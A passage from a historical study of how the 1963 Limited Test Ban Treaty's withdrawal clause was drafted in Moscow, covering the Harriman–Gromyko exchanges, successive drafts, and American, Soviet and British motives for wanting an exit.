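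Gromyko said on 18 July that he was proceeding on the understanding that the peaceful-uses clause was gone, although the two sides had not agreed on a withdrawal clause. Harriman reserved his answer until he heard from Washington. On 19 July he confirmed that the United States would drop the peaceful-uses clause, "though with reluctance", but only if Moscow accepted a withdrawal clause with the changes Washington wanted.

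The United States gave up less than it appeared to. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any American engineering explosion in the three environments under the first part of the clause, and it kept the same veto under the amendment article. Washington did lose the chance to proceed with the consent of just two other governments, without a majority of all the parties. Harriman and Fisher had this in mind when they proposed a simple majority for amendments, which they said would help the future Plowshare programme, the American project to use nuclear explosions in engineering. Gromyko accepted a simple majority on 22 July.

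The concession still carried some political risk at home. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* notes that a participant at the 21 July meeting in Washington warned that outlawing peaceful uses would cause some problems. To protect the administration as best he could, Harriman told Gromyko on 22 July that the United States had considered a new canal across Panama, and that Khrushchev had spoken to him the day before about Soviet plans to build canals and reverse the flow of a river. Such projects might one day need nuclear explosions. According to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, Gromyko agreed that the Soviet position did not prejudge the question for the future. Harriman said he could now report that any party might request an amendment and that the Soviet government would consider it without prior commitment.

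## 18 to 22 July 1963: from a Soviet draft to the final wording

By the evening of 17 July, Gromyko had more or less accepted that the treaty would have a withdrawal clause, but the two sides still disagreed about the grounds for withdrawal. They needed four more sessions to agree on the wording. The U.S. State Department's summary of its published documents is therefore too early in treating the clause as settled on 17 July, when the United States offered to give up the peaceful-uses clause in exchange for it.

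### A clause without violators

The session of Thursday 18 July started at half past four, an hour and a half later than usual, at Soviet request. Gromyko talked first about the non-aggression pact, then turned abruptly to withdrawal and asked whether Harriman could by any chance now agree to leave the clause out. When Harriman refused, Gromyko said the latest American text had changed little, but the Soviet side could perhaps supply its own wording, and he read out a draft.

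The American delegation described this draft in its report to the State Department and sent the text in a separate telegram. The draft treated withdrawal as an exercise of every state's sovereignty and provided for advance notice. It allowed withdrawal in "extraordinary circumstances", a phrase that appears in the delegation's report of the next day's session. Gromyko thought it helpful that the draft did not mention "violators" and so cast no doubt on anyone's intentions.

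The Western drafts listed events, and a government that wanted to leave had to point to one of them. Other governments could look at the evidence and disagree. The Soviet draft named no events. It required only that the situation be extraordinary, and it let the government that wanted to leave decide whether it was.

Harriman said the proposal seemed "very interesting" at first glance, but that he wanted to study it and hear from Washington. Hailsham thanked Gromyko for the Soviet spirit of accommodation and promised to refer the text to London.

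### Ball's objection

Moscow was seven hours ahead of Washington, so Kennedy's advisers were able to discuss the Soviet draft the same day. *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records the meeting. Before the president arrived, someone remarked that the delegation in Moscow had "pact fever" and needed slowing down. The group then went through three proposed versions of the withdrawal article with Kennedy. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said everyone present agreed that the Soviets wanted a test ban, so they would accept what the United States wanted if it waited.

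George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty containing the Soviet clause. He expected senators to conclude that the commitment meant nothing if a party could denounce the treaty for reasons unrelated to a test ban. He added that Moscow had justified its return to testing in 1961 in much the same terms.

The comparison was fair. In September 1961 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, told an American colleague that Soviet military activity was a reaction to Kennedy's military buildup and the more advanced American nuclear weapons programme, according to a record summarized by Burr and Montford. A government could easily have called either an extraordinary circumstance. Under a treaty with the Soviet clause, Moscow could have lawfully resumed testing in 1961 for the reasons it actually gave, so on this point the treaty would have improved on the moratorium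 only by requiring advance notice of withdrawal.

### "Nuclear explosion" or a breaking point

Harriman had Washington's answer by Friday afternoon. According to the delegation's report to the State Department, he told Gromyko that "extraordinary circumstances" could mean almost anything, and asked him to replace the phrase with "any nuclear explosion has occurred in prohibited environments". He also asked for a time limit on the reasons a party could use to withdraw, which he called a statute of limitations. He presented both changes as helpful to Moscow because they would give parties fewer reasons and opportunities to leave.

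The new American wording was simpler than the text of 17 July. It did not mention violations, and it applied no matter who had set off the explosion. An explosion that nobody could trace would clearly have been a ground for withdrawal, as in the 1962 draft. In other ways the wording was narrower. If one country was helping another to prepare an atmospheric test, the other parties would have had to wait until the bomb went off before they could withdraw. An underground test whose debris crossed a border would have violated the treaty, but arguably would not have been a ground for withdrawal, because the explosion took place underground.

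Hailsham's instructions from London were "less precise and categorical" than Harriman's, but they allowed him to accept the American text. He argued that a test ban treaty should tie withdrawal to nuclear explosions.

Gromyko answered that this was the old Western formula, which pointed to a violator. He had made allowance for Congress and expected Washington to take account of Soviet difficulties in return. He denied that the Soviet wording expanded the reasons for withdrawal, saying that it gave states the right to make their own decision and explain their motives.

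Harriman then said that he had instructions not to accept the Soviet wording, that the American requirement was not a whim, and that the talks might break down over the issue. Gromyko did not doubt that Harriman had such instructions, but he resented being told to accept a position or have no agreement. He said it would be very bad if only one side made concessions. Harriman denied that his approach was take-it-or-leave-it.

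Before the session ended, Harriman tried to meet the objection about violators. He pointed out that a country outside the three could set off the explosion, and said he did not expect any of the three to do so. He suggested that if the word "prohibited" sounded accusing, the text could refer to the three environments "described above". Gromyko said this changed the situation very little. Hailsham then asked whether Moscow would object to any definition tied to a nuclear event, even one that did not imply a violation, and Gromyko replied, "Yes, indeed!"

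So Gromyko's objection to naming violators could not have been the whole reason. When Hailsham pressed him, he said it was better to use broader language that would cover explosions, and "all of us would understand that this is what is referred to". It was strange to defend this position so firmly, because he lost little by writing the word down if everyone understood the clause to mean explosions.

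Burr and Montford suggest that Gromyko may have wanted to avoid implying that Washington was pressing Moscow to do something about China's nuclear programme. French testing is another possible explanation, since Khrushchev had left the Soviet reservation about it undefined. The American wording would not have covered French underground tests, while "extraordinary circumstances" could. Gromyko gave neither reason in the sessions, and both are guesses.

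The Soviet side also handed over a complete draft treaty that day. Harriman and Fisher described it in *Telegram 224 from Moscow, July 19* as "purporting to include compilation of all positions to date". The withdrawal clause was Article IV in this draft and kept that number in the final treaty. Gromyko said the draft could be a basis for agreement if the parties also agreed on the non-aggression pact, which he called the main difficulty in the talks. Harriman thought the withdrawal clause was the last problem left to settle.

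### The power to leave and the right to leave

After reading the report of this session, William Foster drafted a reply, which Rusk and Ball cleared. The State Department told Harriman to "sit tight", because the Soviet version would produce a "totally illusory arrangement" that the Senate would undoubtedly reject. It also suggested that he ease the tension with an informal talk about the difference between the power to abrogate a treaty and the right to withdraw from it. Fisher and John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, could help him explain it.

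No police force can make a government keep a promise not to test, and Foster accepted that a state could in practice always leave a treaty if its "supreme national interest" was in jeopardy. In his account, however, a state had a legal right to leave only if another party violated the treaty, if something happened that international law recognized as an exception, or if the treaty itself provided for withdrawal.

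Without a withdrawal clause, the United States could still have resumed atmospheric testing if China tested a bomb, but it might not have had a legal right to do so. China was not a party to the treaty, so its test would not have been a violation, and the United States could have lawfully resumed testing only if China's test met one of the exceptions in international law. A suitable withdrawal clause would have made resuming lawful without such an exception.

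Foster also answered Gromyko's complaint that a withdrawal clause weakened the treaty. He argued that if a state left in circumstances both sides thought justified, but the treaty gave it no right to leave, a respectable government would have broken a treaty and everyone would understand why. This would reduce the dignity of treaties in general. A withdrawal clause would avoid that without taking away any of a state's sovereignty.

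Gromyko did not accept the starting point. He held that the right to withdraw came from sovereignty itself. The final text allowed both governments to keep their views of where the right came from. Each party has "the right to withdraw", as Washington wanted, "in exercising its national sovereignty", as Moscow wanted.

The final clause also made the distinction between the bare power to leave and a legal right to do so less important than Foster intended. He had described the bare power in terms of danger to a state's supreme national interest. Article IV made almost the same danger the condition for a legal right, adding only that the events must relate to the treaty's subject matter. The distinction still mattered for timing, because only a government that relies on Article IV has to wait out the notice period.

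### "Related to the contents of the treaty"

The negotiators met again at eleven on Saturday morning, 20 July. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20* is the delegation's account of the session. Harriman had reread the record of the previous day and offered Gromyko a compromise. The United States would give up any reference to a violation if the Soviet Union would accept a reference to a nuclear explosion. He argued that the Soviet language was so sweeping that the treaty would seem illusory and lack "dignity in eyes of world". Both points came from Foster's message, although Harriman apparently did not explain the theory behind them.

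This was a small offer. The American text of 19 July had already left out violations, and the only new change was to replace "prohibited environments" with "three environments previously described". Gromyko called it very minor. Harriman said it was at least an improvement on the original Western text, and Gromyko admitted there had been some improvement.

Gromyko then made the more important concession. Harriman and Hailsham had complained that a state could base its withdrawal on considerations far broader than the treaty. Gromyko said he had already explained this in detail but, to prevent any misunderstanding, would propose another version with the words "related to the contents of the treaty". By presenting the change as a clarification, he avoided appearing to give in to Harriman's threat. He then switched to English and accepted the American wording on general and complete disarmament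 in the preamble.

It is hard to tell whether the threat had worked. Gromyko evidently arrived with the new wording ready, before he had heard Harriman's offer that morning. He could have prepared it overnight in response to the talk of a breaking point, or held it in reserve from the start. Either way, he gave up little, since he had said on Friday that everyone would understand the clause to refer to nuclear explosions.

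Hailsham called the new wording a substantial improvement and said he did not wish to minimize the Soviet effort, although he too had to consult his government. Harriman was more reserved. Near the end of the session, he still listed withdrawal as the article that caused the most difficulty.

The added words met about half of Ball's objection. Usatchev had given two reasons for the Soviet tests of 1961. One, Kennedy's general military buildup, would no longer have qualified as grounds for withdrawal, because it was not related to a ban on nuclear tests. The other, the more advanced American weapons programme, might still have qualified. The United States had tested many more weapons than the Soviet Union before the moratorium, and Moscow could have argued that the resulting gap was closely related to the contents of the treaty.

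On Friday 19 July Harriman was under instructions to reject the Soviet language, but Washington dropped its demand for the words "nuclear explosion" over that weekend. CIA director John McCone attended the special meeting at the State Department on Sunday 21 July, and his notes are in the department's records. Those present generally agreed that the negotiations were reasonably satisfactory. McCone said that a withdrawal clause "related to the content of the treaty" with 60 to 90 days' notice was all right, and that he preferred a shorter notice period. He noted no objection to the missing words.

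### A change in the English only

On Monday 22 July Gromyko asked whether there were any comments on the Soviet proposal. Harriman suggested leaving the Russian text alone and changing two expressions in the English translation. According to the delegation's report to the State Department, "contents" became "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" became "extraordinary events". Gromyko agreed, apparently without argument. By Thursday 25 July, when the negotiators initialled the treaty, Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, could print the article in its final form, except that it had "supreme interest" instead of "supreme interests".

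The Russian clause still refers to *isklyuchitelnye obstoyatelstva*, or exceptional circumstances, connected with the treaty's *soderzhanie*, or content. Changing "circumstances" to "events" made the English narrower, because an event happens at a particular time, while circumstances can develop over years. A side that gradually fell behind because its rival was learning more from underground tests could call this an exceptional circumstance, but it would have more trouble identifying an extraordinary event.

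The second change probably broadened the English wording slightly. The treaty's "contents" could mean only what its articles cover, while its "subject matter" is nuclear testing as a whole. The difference is small because the treaty's text covers most of that topic anyway. Its preamble states the aim of ending all test explosions, including underground ones.

Article V, as reproduced in the University of Oslo's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), makes the English and Russian texts "equally authentic". The negotiators initialled both versions at the foot of each page, according to the official American edition, the U.S. Department of State's *Nuclear Weapon Tests Ban* (1963). Under the rule later set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter should presume that the two texts mean the same thing and, if a difference remains, choose the meaning that best reconciles them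 in the light of the treaty's purpose. A sudden and identifiable change, such as a Chinese nuclear test, would satisfy both versions, while a slow change would satisfy the Russian more easily than the English.

But the question was unlikely to reach an outside interpreter, because each party decides for itself whether the conditions hold. The law journal note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes Schwelb as accepting this "auto-interpretation" while insisting that a party must decide in good faith. A Soviet government could in good faith have consulted the Russian text and read the clause as covering circumstances. The translation therefore mainly affected its American readers, above all the senators, who would see a clause about events rather than circumstances.

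The delegations made one more small change on 22 July, when Gromyko accepted Harriman's suggestion that another article refer to notices of withdrawal. Afterwards, Harriman asked him in private whether the withdrawal article might also express the hope that all countries would join the treaty. Harriman reported that Gromyko promised to study the idea but doubted it would be useful. The final article does not include it.

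### The drafts compared

The table shows the Western draft of 1962 and the five versions discussed in Moscow. The entries for 18 to 20 July rely partly on the delegation's descriptions. For the notice period and time limit on 19 July, the table gives the most probable reading of two telegrams that seem to conflict.

| Draft | Grounds | Who decides | Procedure before or with notice | Notice period |
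|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 1962, Western | Violation by a party; an outsider's test that might jeopardize the party's security; an untraceable test that does so | Withdrawing party | Request a conference; notice when it ends or after 60 days | 60 days according to Dean; three months according to Bunn and Timerbaev |
| 17 July 1963, American | Violation by a party; the same conduct by any other state | Withdrawing party | Consult the other parties; give notice 60 to 120 days after the event | At least 60 days |
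| 18 July, Soviet | "Extraordinary circumstances" | Withdrawing party | None reported | Three months |
| 19 July, American amendments | A nuclear explosion in the prohibited environments | Withdrawing party | Give notice within a time limit, probably nine months after the explosion | Three months |
| 20 July, Soviet | Extraordinary circumstances "related to the contents of the treaty" | Withdrawing party | None reported | Three months |
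| 22 July, agreed text | Extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of the treaty, that have jeopardized the party's supreme interests | Withdrawing party | None | Three months |

The column on who decides is the same in every row. The two sides argued for days about the grounds for withdrawal, but neither suggested letting a conference, a court or the other parties overrule a government that said the grounds existed. The American wording would have limited what a government could claim, and a false claim about an explosion would have been easier to expose than a doubtful one about supreme interests.

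The procedure became steadily less demanding, and by 19 July the main requirement left was the American time limit. Harriman kept the time limit in the text he offered on 20 July, but the final clause omits it, and the reports of the last two sessions contain no argument about it. The Americans apparently dropped it together with the words "nuclear explosion".

### Who wrote "supreme interests" and "three months"

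The phrase "supreme interests" almost certainly came from the Soviet side. The Russian text of Article IV contains the words *vysshie interesy*, or supreme interests. On 22 July the delegations changed two English expressions but left the Russian as it was, so unless the drafting committee revised the clause afterwards, this is the wording Gromyko proposed on 20 July. He had also spoken on 19 July of states guided by "supreme considerations of their own".

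When Foster wrote of a state's "supreme national interest" in his message to Harriman, he was probably repeating Soviet wording, because he wrote after the session of 19 July, when Washington already had the Soviet draft. It is less certain that the phrase was already in the draft of 18 July. The delegation sent the Soviet wording in separate telegrams, which are not among the 27 documents in the Office of the Historian's *July 1963*, a list from its supplementary volume on arms control. The reports of the sessions do not name the Soviet official who wrote the clause.

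The notice period is more confusing. In the report of 19 July, Harriman says that a "nine-month notification period" could be lengthened or shortened if the Soviets desired. Foster's message about the same session describes the Soviet version as allowing a party to leave on 90 days' notice. If both men meant the time between giving notice and leaving the treaty, somebody must have cut it from nine months to three by 22 July, but none of the reports mentions such a change.

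The nine months were probably the American time limit. On this reading, a party would have had to give notice within nine months of the explosion it was relying on, then wait three months before leaving. Harriman mentioned the figure while explaining the American amendments and offered to change it if the Soviets wished, which would have been odd if they had proposed it themselves. Hailsham then remarked that he had no particular opinion about the length of the statute of limitations, as if Harriman had just raised the subject. The delegation may instead have written "nine-month" by mistake for "ninety-day". Either way, the Soviet draft provided for about three months' notice, which fits the 60 to 90 days that McCone discussed on 21 July.

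The Soviet draft thus contained the words "three months", but the idea of a notice period was Western, and the number may have been too. If Bunn and Timerbaev are right that the partial draft of 1962 required three months, the Soviet drafters could have copied the number from the paper that Harriman gave Khrushchev on 15 July.

### What each side gained

Moscow had wanted no withdrawal clause and had to accept one, but it did well on the wording. The article is the Soviet draft plus one qualification, which the Soviet side also wrote. The clause does not mention violations, explosions or any kind of country. It leaves room for a Soviet withdrawal over French tests, perhaps even underground ones, and presents withdrawal as an exercise of sovereignty. A Soviet government could have left without attending a conference or consulting anyone, although Gromyko had never publicly objected to explaining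 a state's reasons for leaving.

Washington obtained the withdrawal clause it thought the Senate required, with a limit on the grounds for withdrawal that the Soviet draft had lacked. It did not obtain the words that Harriman had called essential. Burr and Montford write that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "could only mean nuclear explosions", and Gromyko's remark of 19 July supports their reading of what the negotiators meant. But the wording is broader than that, and a later government could invoke it regardless of what Gromyko had meant. Bundy's prediction was half right. The Soviets made some concessions when the Americans waited, but the Americans made the remaining ones.

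The Americans also gave up the requirement that a departing state discuss its reasons with the other parties. That left only the notice period and the risk of embarrassment to slow a government that wanted to withdraw.

In some ways the Soviet clause suited American needs better than the American drafts. It was simpler and quicker, as the Joint Chiefs had wanted, with a wait of three months instead of the minimum of 120 days in the text of 17 July. A party that discovered an old hidden test could also cite it without having to meet a deadline.

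The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records a White House discussion on 23 July of what the United States would do about China. It would not withdraw merely because China announced that it would not sign, but it would reconsider its position if China appeared to be about to test a weapon. The broader grounds in the agreed clause allowed for this, whereas the wording that Harriman had demanded four days earlier would have required the United States to wait for the explosion.

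## Why each government wanted to be able to leave

In Moscow, Harriman defended the withdrawal clause mainly by citing the need for Senate approval. American officials gave one another the same reason in private, so they evidently believed it. But they also worried about a Chinese bomb, a sudden Soviet return to testing, and relying on a treaty without inspectors. They would probably have wanted a way out even if the Senate had had no vote.

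### The Senate as a constraint and as an argument

No Soviet diplomat was present on 18 July when Ball warned that the Senate might reject the Soviet clause. Kennedy took the danger seriously. According to the record published by the Office of the Historian, he agreed at that meeting to see Senator John Pastore and telephone Senator Clinton Anderson, so that they would not come out against the treaty before the talks ended. Some members of Congress had already been uneasy the year before. The Office of the Historian lists a letter of 25 July 1962, a month before the West submitted its drafts in Geneva, in which Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Henry Jackson told Kennedy of their concern over the American negotiating position.

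It is much less clear how many votes were at risk. James Goodby, who wrote most of the 1962 partial draft with his colleague Thomas Pickering, remembered asking key senators about a limited ban. Most saw no problem with it, he said in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats. But his draft contained a withdrawal clause, so we cannot infer from their answers how they would have felt about a treaty without one. His memory of the clause may also be unreliable, since he recalled that the Soviets accepted his draft with "very minor changes".

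McCone's notes, published by the State Department, record mixed responses from senators during the Moscow talks. On 21 July Anderson endorsed the treaty and told him that Jackson, Stuart Symington and Richard Russell would support it too. But at dinner that evening Jackson refused to commit himself. He was angry with McNamara over the TFX, a military aircraft programme, and said he still had to settle his position with Symington and Russell. Two days later Rusk returned from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and reported a good chance that every member except Frank Lausche would vote for the treaty. Neither McCone nor Rusk mentioned any senator asking for a withdrawal clause.

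The administration was therefore predicting how senators would react and had not counted votes on the point, but the prediction was reasonable. After Rusk had consulted three Senate committees, the State Department warned Harriman that senators would give the text "the most minute examination" (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Senators reading that closely would have noticed that a treaty of unlimited duration had no provision for withdrawal. They also could not have pointed to strong public demand to justify supporting it. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) described public opinion a week before the talks as favourable but cautious.

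Harriman also found the Senate useful in negotiations. He raised it again on 25 July in a dispute over an exchange of letters, when the withdrawal clause was no longer at issue. Harriman reported in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* that he had told Gromyko the problem was getting votes and that, because of the China lobby, Gromyko's letter would make matters worse. Gromyko could not make the same argument, since everyone knew that the Soviet legislature approved whatever the government sent it.

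The argument about the Senate was weaker when Washington applied it to the clause's wording. On 19 July the State Department was sure that the Senate would reject the Soviet clause, but that weekend the department accepted most of it with one qualification. Washington seems to have needed a withdrawal clause to satisfy the Senate, but to have had much more freedom over what it said.

A decision from October 1963 helps to separate concern about the Senate from the other motives. Washington and Moscow were then working on an arrangement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Ball reported that Kennedy favoured a UN General Assembly resolution, which "would avoid Congressional problems". The Committee of Principals, the senior officials who coordinated arms control policy, nevertheless agreed that the United States should make a statement to take the place of a withdrawal clause, according to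 a State Department editorial note. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records that Foster had stressed the need to be able to review the arrangement and withdraw, because it provided for no inspection. The test ban did not provide for inspection either.

The comparison is imperfect because Foster knew that some people in Congress thought the administration was rushing, and the statement may have been partly for their benefit. Still, officials who wanted an exit only to win Senate votes would have had little reason to look for a substitute once they had found a way to avoid the vote.

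### The Joint Chiefs and the fear of another 1961

Senators would ask the Joint Chiefs of Staff what they thought of a test ban, so Kennedy could not treat the military and the Senate as separate problems. The Chiefs had been unhappy for months. In April 1963 the Committee of Principals agreed that a comprehensive ban was still in the national interest, but General Maxwell Taylor, the Chiefs' chairman, entered a reservation, according to the Office of the Historian's *Actions Taken at Committee of Principals Meeting, April 17*. The Chiefs objected to a treaty that banned even underground explosions too small to detect.

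On 9 July, two days before Harriman left, Taylor suggested studying again whether even an atmospheric ban was to America's advantage. McNamara thought a formal discussion was undesirable at that moment, and Kennedy agreed. Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* quotes the notes on this exchange by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

Kennedy explained his reasons to Taylor, McNamara and Vice President Lyndon Johnson immediately afterwards, in a conversation he taped. He feared that the Chiefs would meet and take a joint position against an atmospheric ban, and that it would leak while Harriman was in Moscow. "God we would be in a terrible shape," he said, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange on Nuclear Test Ban* (2007). He did not mind the Chiefs testifying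 against the treaty once he had presented his case. He spoke to each of them separately the following week and to all of them together on 23 July.

The Chiefs' paper of 16 July, published by the State Department, gives the clearest military case for an exit. They wanted the United States to stay ready to test in the atmosphere in case the Soviet Union resumed testing there, or in case the US government chose to leave because it judged the treaty "contrary to the national interest". The second reason is broad because it requires neither a violation nor an explosion, and it is closer to the clause Gromyko proposed two days later than to anything Harriman was asking for.

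The Chiefs also doubted that the government would use its right to leave. Unless a violation was flagrant, they expected withdrawal to run into three difficulties:

- American experts would have to agree that a violation had happened.
- The government would need evidence that it could show to the world.
- It would have to prove that the violation mattered enough to justify leaving, while friendly and neutral countries urged it to overlook the matter.

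They pointed to the recent American reaction to evidence of Soviet atmospheric tests in June 1963 as an example of the trouble to expect. They proposed treating "reasonable evidence" of a test as sufficient and being willing to withdraw because of it. No withdrawal clause could have guaranteed that willingness, but one that left the judgment to each party at least did not add a legal burden of proof to the political one.

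The events of 1961 gave these worries some force. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the testing moratorium as a success that ended in failure, since it held for nearly three years and across two presidencies before the Soviet Union resumed testing. Its end embarrassed Kennedy. After the third Soviet explosion he told Adlai Stevenson, his UN ambassador, "They had spit in our eye three times." He wanted the first American test in reply to be larger than the first Soviet one, which had a yield of about 100 kilotons. Seaborg told him that the commission could not arrange a large test before 15 September, and the test that day yielded 2.6 kilotons, according to Burr and Montford.

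The United States was not much better prepared in the summer of 1963. On 10 June Kennedy publicly promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, from General Taylor's papers, explains that he did so partly because officials expected a new Soviet atmospheric series soon and could not have an American one ready until the summer of 1964. Those dates imply that the Americans needed about a year to prepare, so a three-month notice period would not have delayed them. A right to leave quickly was of little use without the readiness to test that the Chiefs also demanded.

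Civilian officials worried less than the Joint Chiefs about the military balance. McNamara had advised Kennedy in 1962 that under an atmospheric ban the United States could continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. He also thought the country would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one. The fear that the Soviet Union would suddenly resume testing, as it had in 1961, was therefore strongest among the Chiefs, and Kennedy wanted the withdrawal clause partly to answer them.

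### The expected Chinese bomb

According to Burr and Montford, checking China's nuclear programme was a central aim of Kennedy's effort to get a test ban. His advisers hoped that a US-Soviet treaty would put pressure on Beijing to stop, or at least isolate it. They also considered military action and a possible understanding with Moscow about it. If the treaty worked as they hoped, nobody would need to leave it because of China.

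Few American officials could count on a test ban to stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons. In October 1962 Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, wrote that China would continue with its plans and that Moscow was unlikely to gain the leverage to change them. The month before, Foster had told senators that China would have nuclear devices within one to three years, which meant between the autumn of 1963 and the autumn of 1965. Analysts at Foster's agency were somewhat more hopeful in February 1963. They did not see a test ban as a serious obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons, but they thought it could press China and France to stop testing early. At a planning meeting on 13 June, some participants believed that a partial ban would have no real effect on the spread of weapons, even though limiting that spread was supposed to be its main purpose.

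The clause thus let a party leave if the treaty failed at one of its main purposes, since the law of breach did not cover a test by a country that had not joined. In a telegram of 23 July, quoted by the Office of the Historian, the State Department said that China was known to be trying to acquire an atomic capability and had already indicated that it would not join.

It is harder to say what the United States would have gained by leaving. Harriman told Gromyko on 16 July that a dangerous China might force America to resume testing to improve its weapons "for defense and deterrence". A first Chinese device would not have threatened a country with thousands of weapons, and the United States could go on improving most of them through underground tests. The Chiefs did list missile defence among the subjects that needed atmospheric tests, and a defence against a small Chinese force might have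 looked more attractive than one against the Soviet Union. Harriman did not discuss this. The president and his advisers had decided only that they would reconsider if a Chinese test appeared imminent, which suggests that they wanted the option to leave but had no plan for using it.

Concern about China probably shaped the American position on grounds for withdrawal more than the Senate did. Senators might have been satisfied with a right to leave after a Soviet violation, but addressing China required a clause that also covered the actions of countries outside the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev's reading of the 1962 draft supports this view.

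### Why Moscow wanted the freedom but not the clause

The evidence on Soviet motives is much thinner. Most of it is what Gromyko and Khrushchev told Western visitors and how those visitors interpreted it, and neither shows directly what the Soviet leaders wanted from the withdrawal clause. Harriman and his colleagues had good reason to study their hosts carefully, but they were still guessing at Soviet motives.

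Gromyko's opposition to a withdrawal clause was consistent with wanting to keep the Soviet Union free to leave. According to the State Department's record, he thought that no one could restrict a state's right to leave. A government that believes this gains no freedom from a withdrawal clause and can only lose some, by accepting limits on its reasons for leaving or a duty to give notice. The doctrine was also convenient, and his statements in the negotiations cannot establish whether it guided Soviet policy or merely served to defend it.

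French testing was the only reason for leaving that Soviet leaders openly mentioned. They had used it before, on 15 May 1961, when they threatened to resume testing if France continued. When the Soviet Union resumed testing that September, Charles Stelle, the acting American representative in Geneva, pointed out that France had not tested since the threat. French testing was thus a weak explanation for the Soviet tests of 1961, however much it annoyed Soviet leaders. Burr and Montford write that Khrushchev had been under pressure from his military to break the moratorium.

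The same thing could have happened under the treaty. A Soviet government that wanted to resume testing for its own military reasons could have cited France, which was allied with its rivals and had not signed. Washington saw the danger of both sides publicizing such reasons. In its telegram of 23 July, it told Harriman to warn the Russians that if they made a public statement about France, the United States would have to make a similar one about China.

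Soviet leaders worried more about Western Europe. They feared that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons, and they distrusted the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared with European allies. The phrase "extraordinary circumstances" would easily have covered either development. After Gromyko added "related to the contents of the treaty", a West German test would still have qualified, but the sharing of existing weapons might not have. Gromyko did not mention West Germany when he defended the Soviet wording on 19 July, so these fears are only a possible motive for it.

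### The quarrel with Beijing

By 18 July Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted a test ban mainly to help him in his struggle with the Chinese for leadership of the international Communist movement. In a telegram that the State Department quotes, he predicted that Khrushchev, unable to get Beijing to sign, would gather as many other signatures as possible to isolate China on a subject about which developing countries felt strongly. Duncan Wilson of the British delegation had a similar impression, although he told Barnett that Moscow also wanted to save money and genuinely wished to reduce tension with the West.

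If Harriman was right, Gromyko's dislike of a withdrawal clause makes more sense. A treaty meant to shame China, the one major Communist state outside it, should look solemn and permanent, and Gromyko complained that an article about leaving would spoil the effect. A clause that referred to explosions by outsiders would have been worse, because everyone would have known that the Americans meant China. The Soviet government would in effect have agreed in advance that a Chinese bomb could justify new American tests, while Chinese leaders were accusing it of siding with Washington. Mao's representative, Deng Xiaoping, was in Moscow for talks with the Soviet party at about the same time and attacked its policies on a range of issues.

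Nothing Khrushchev said supports the idea that Moscow wanted an exit because of China. American officials assumed that a Chinese bomb would worry Moscow too. Sherman Kent of the CIA argued that if China attacked an American ally in Asia, the Soviet Union would have to choose between abandoning China and risking nuclear war. But when Harriman hinted at a common interest in stopping China, Khrushchev did not take up the hint. Khrushchev said that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons, though he may have been hiding his real view from Harriman.

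Historians and participants disagree about Khrushchev's wider motives. Seaborg, in *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, describes trust growing gradually between the two leaders, starting with the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis. He drew on his own records and Harriman's, so his book is not a fully independent check on Harriman's telegrams. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues instead that the pressure that led Moscow to put missiles in Cuba later led it to accept the test ban, and that Khrushchev backed down on both. Khrushchev gave this reading some support when he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position".

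Each view fits part of what Gromyko did. A government trying to isolate China would want a treaty without an exit. A government that knew it was behind would want to be able to leave if the Americans moved further ahead, and might prefer "extraordinary circumstances" to a short list of explosions as the grounds for leaving. The first motive could explain the Soviet position of 16 July, and the second could explain the draft of 18 July. Soviet instructions to Gromyko would be much better evidence than this inference.

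On 31 July, six days after the negotiators initialled the treaty, the Chinese government publicly called it "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It said the three powers were trying to preserve their nuclear monopoly, and objected that they could still test underground and go on making and stockpiling weapons. It proposed a world conference on the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. In a second statement, on 15 August, it said that in 1959 Moscow had torn up an agreement to help China with military technology. Beijing and Moscow both exaggerated in this exchange, so neither government's account of the other's motives is reliable.

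China had no intention of joining the treaty, and it objected mainly to what the nuclear powers could do while they remained in it. The right to withdraw was not among its main complaints. When an American senator asked whether the treaty restricted the use of nuclear weapons in war, Senator J. William Fulbright referred him to a Soviet answer to a somewhat similar Chinese criticism.

### London's interest in notice

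Britain helped write the Western withdrawal clause of 1962. Goodby went through five drafts of the partial treaty with the British before he showed it to the Defense Department. But the British government had less reason than the other two to want an exit for itself. Hailsham told Gromyko that he did not see Britain withdrawing, and on 19 July he said London was less concerned about France and China.

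Britain was more likely to see another party withdraw from the treaty than to withdraw itself. Macmillan badly wanted an agreement. On 12 July he told Harriman that he would accept a test ban without a summit meeting, and volunteered to deal with France himself. If Washington or Moscow later resumed testing overnight, as Moscow had in 1961, he would lose the main result of years of diplomacy. A notice period would give him three months to try to prevent that. Hailsham did not give this reason, but it fits his warning about sudden withdrawal better than any British wish to leave.

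His concern about secret understandings had more to do with domestic politics. He expected criticism in Parliament if he agreed to omit the clause, and told Gromyko that gaps in a treaty were "hidden rocks" that an opposition could use. A private arrangement about France or China would have been even riskier, because ministers would have had to defend the treaty while concealing some of its terms. Britain could accept the Soviet and American reservations as long as both governments stated them openly.

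## The clause in the Senate, August and September 1963

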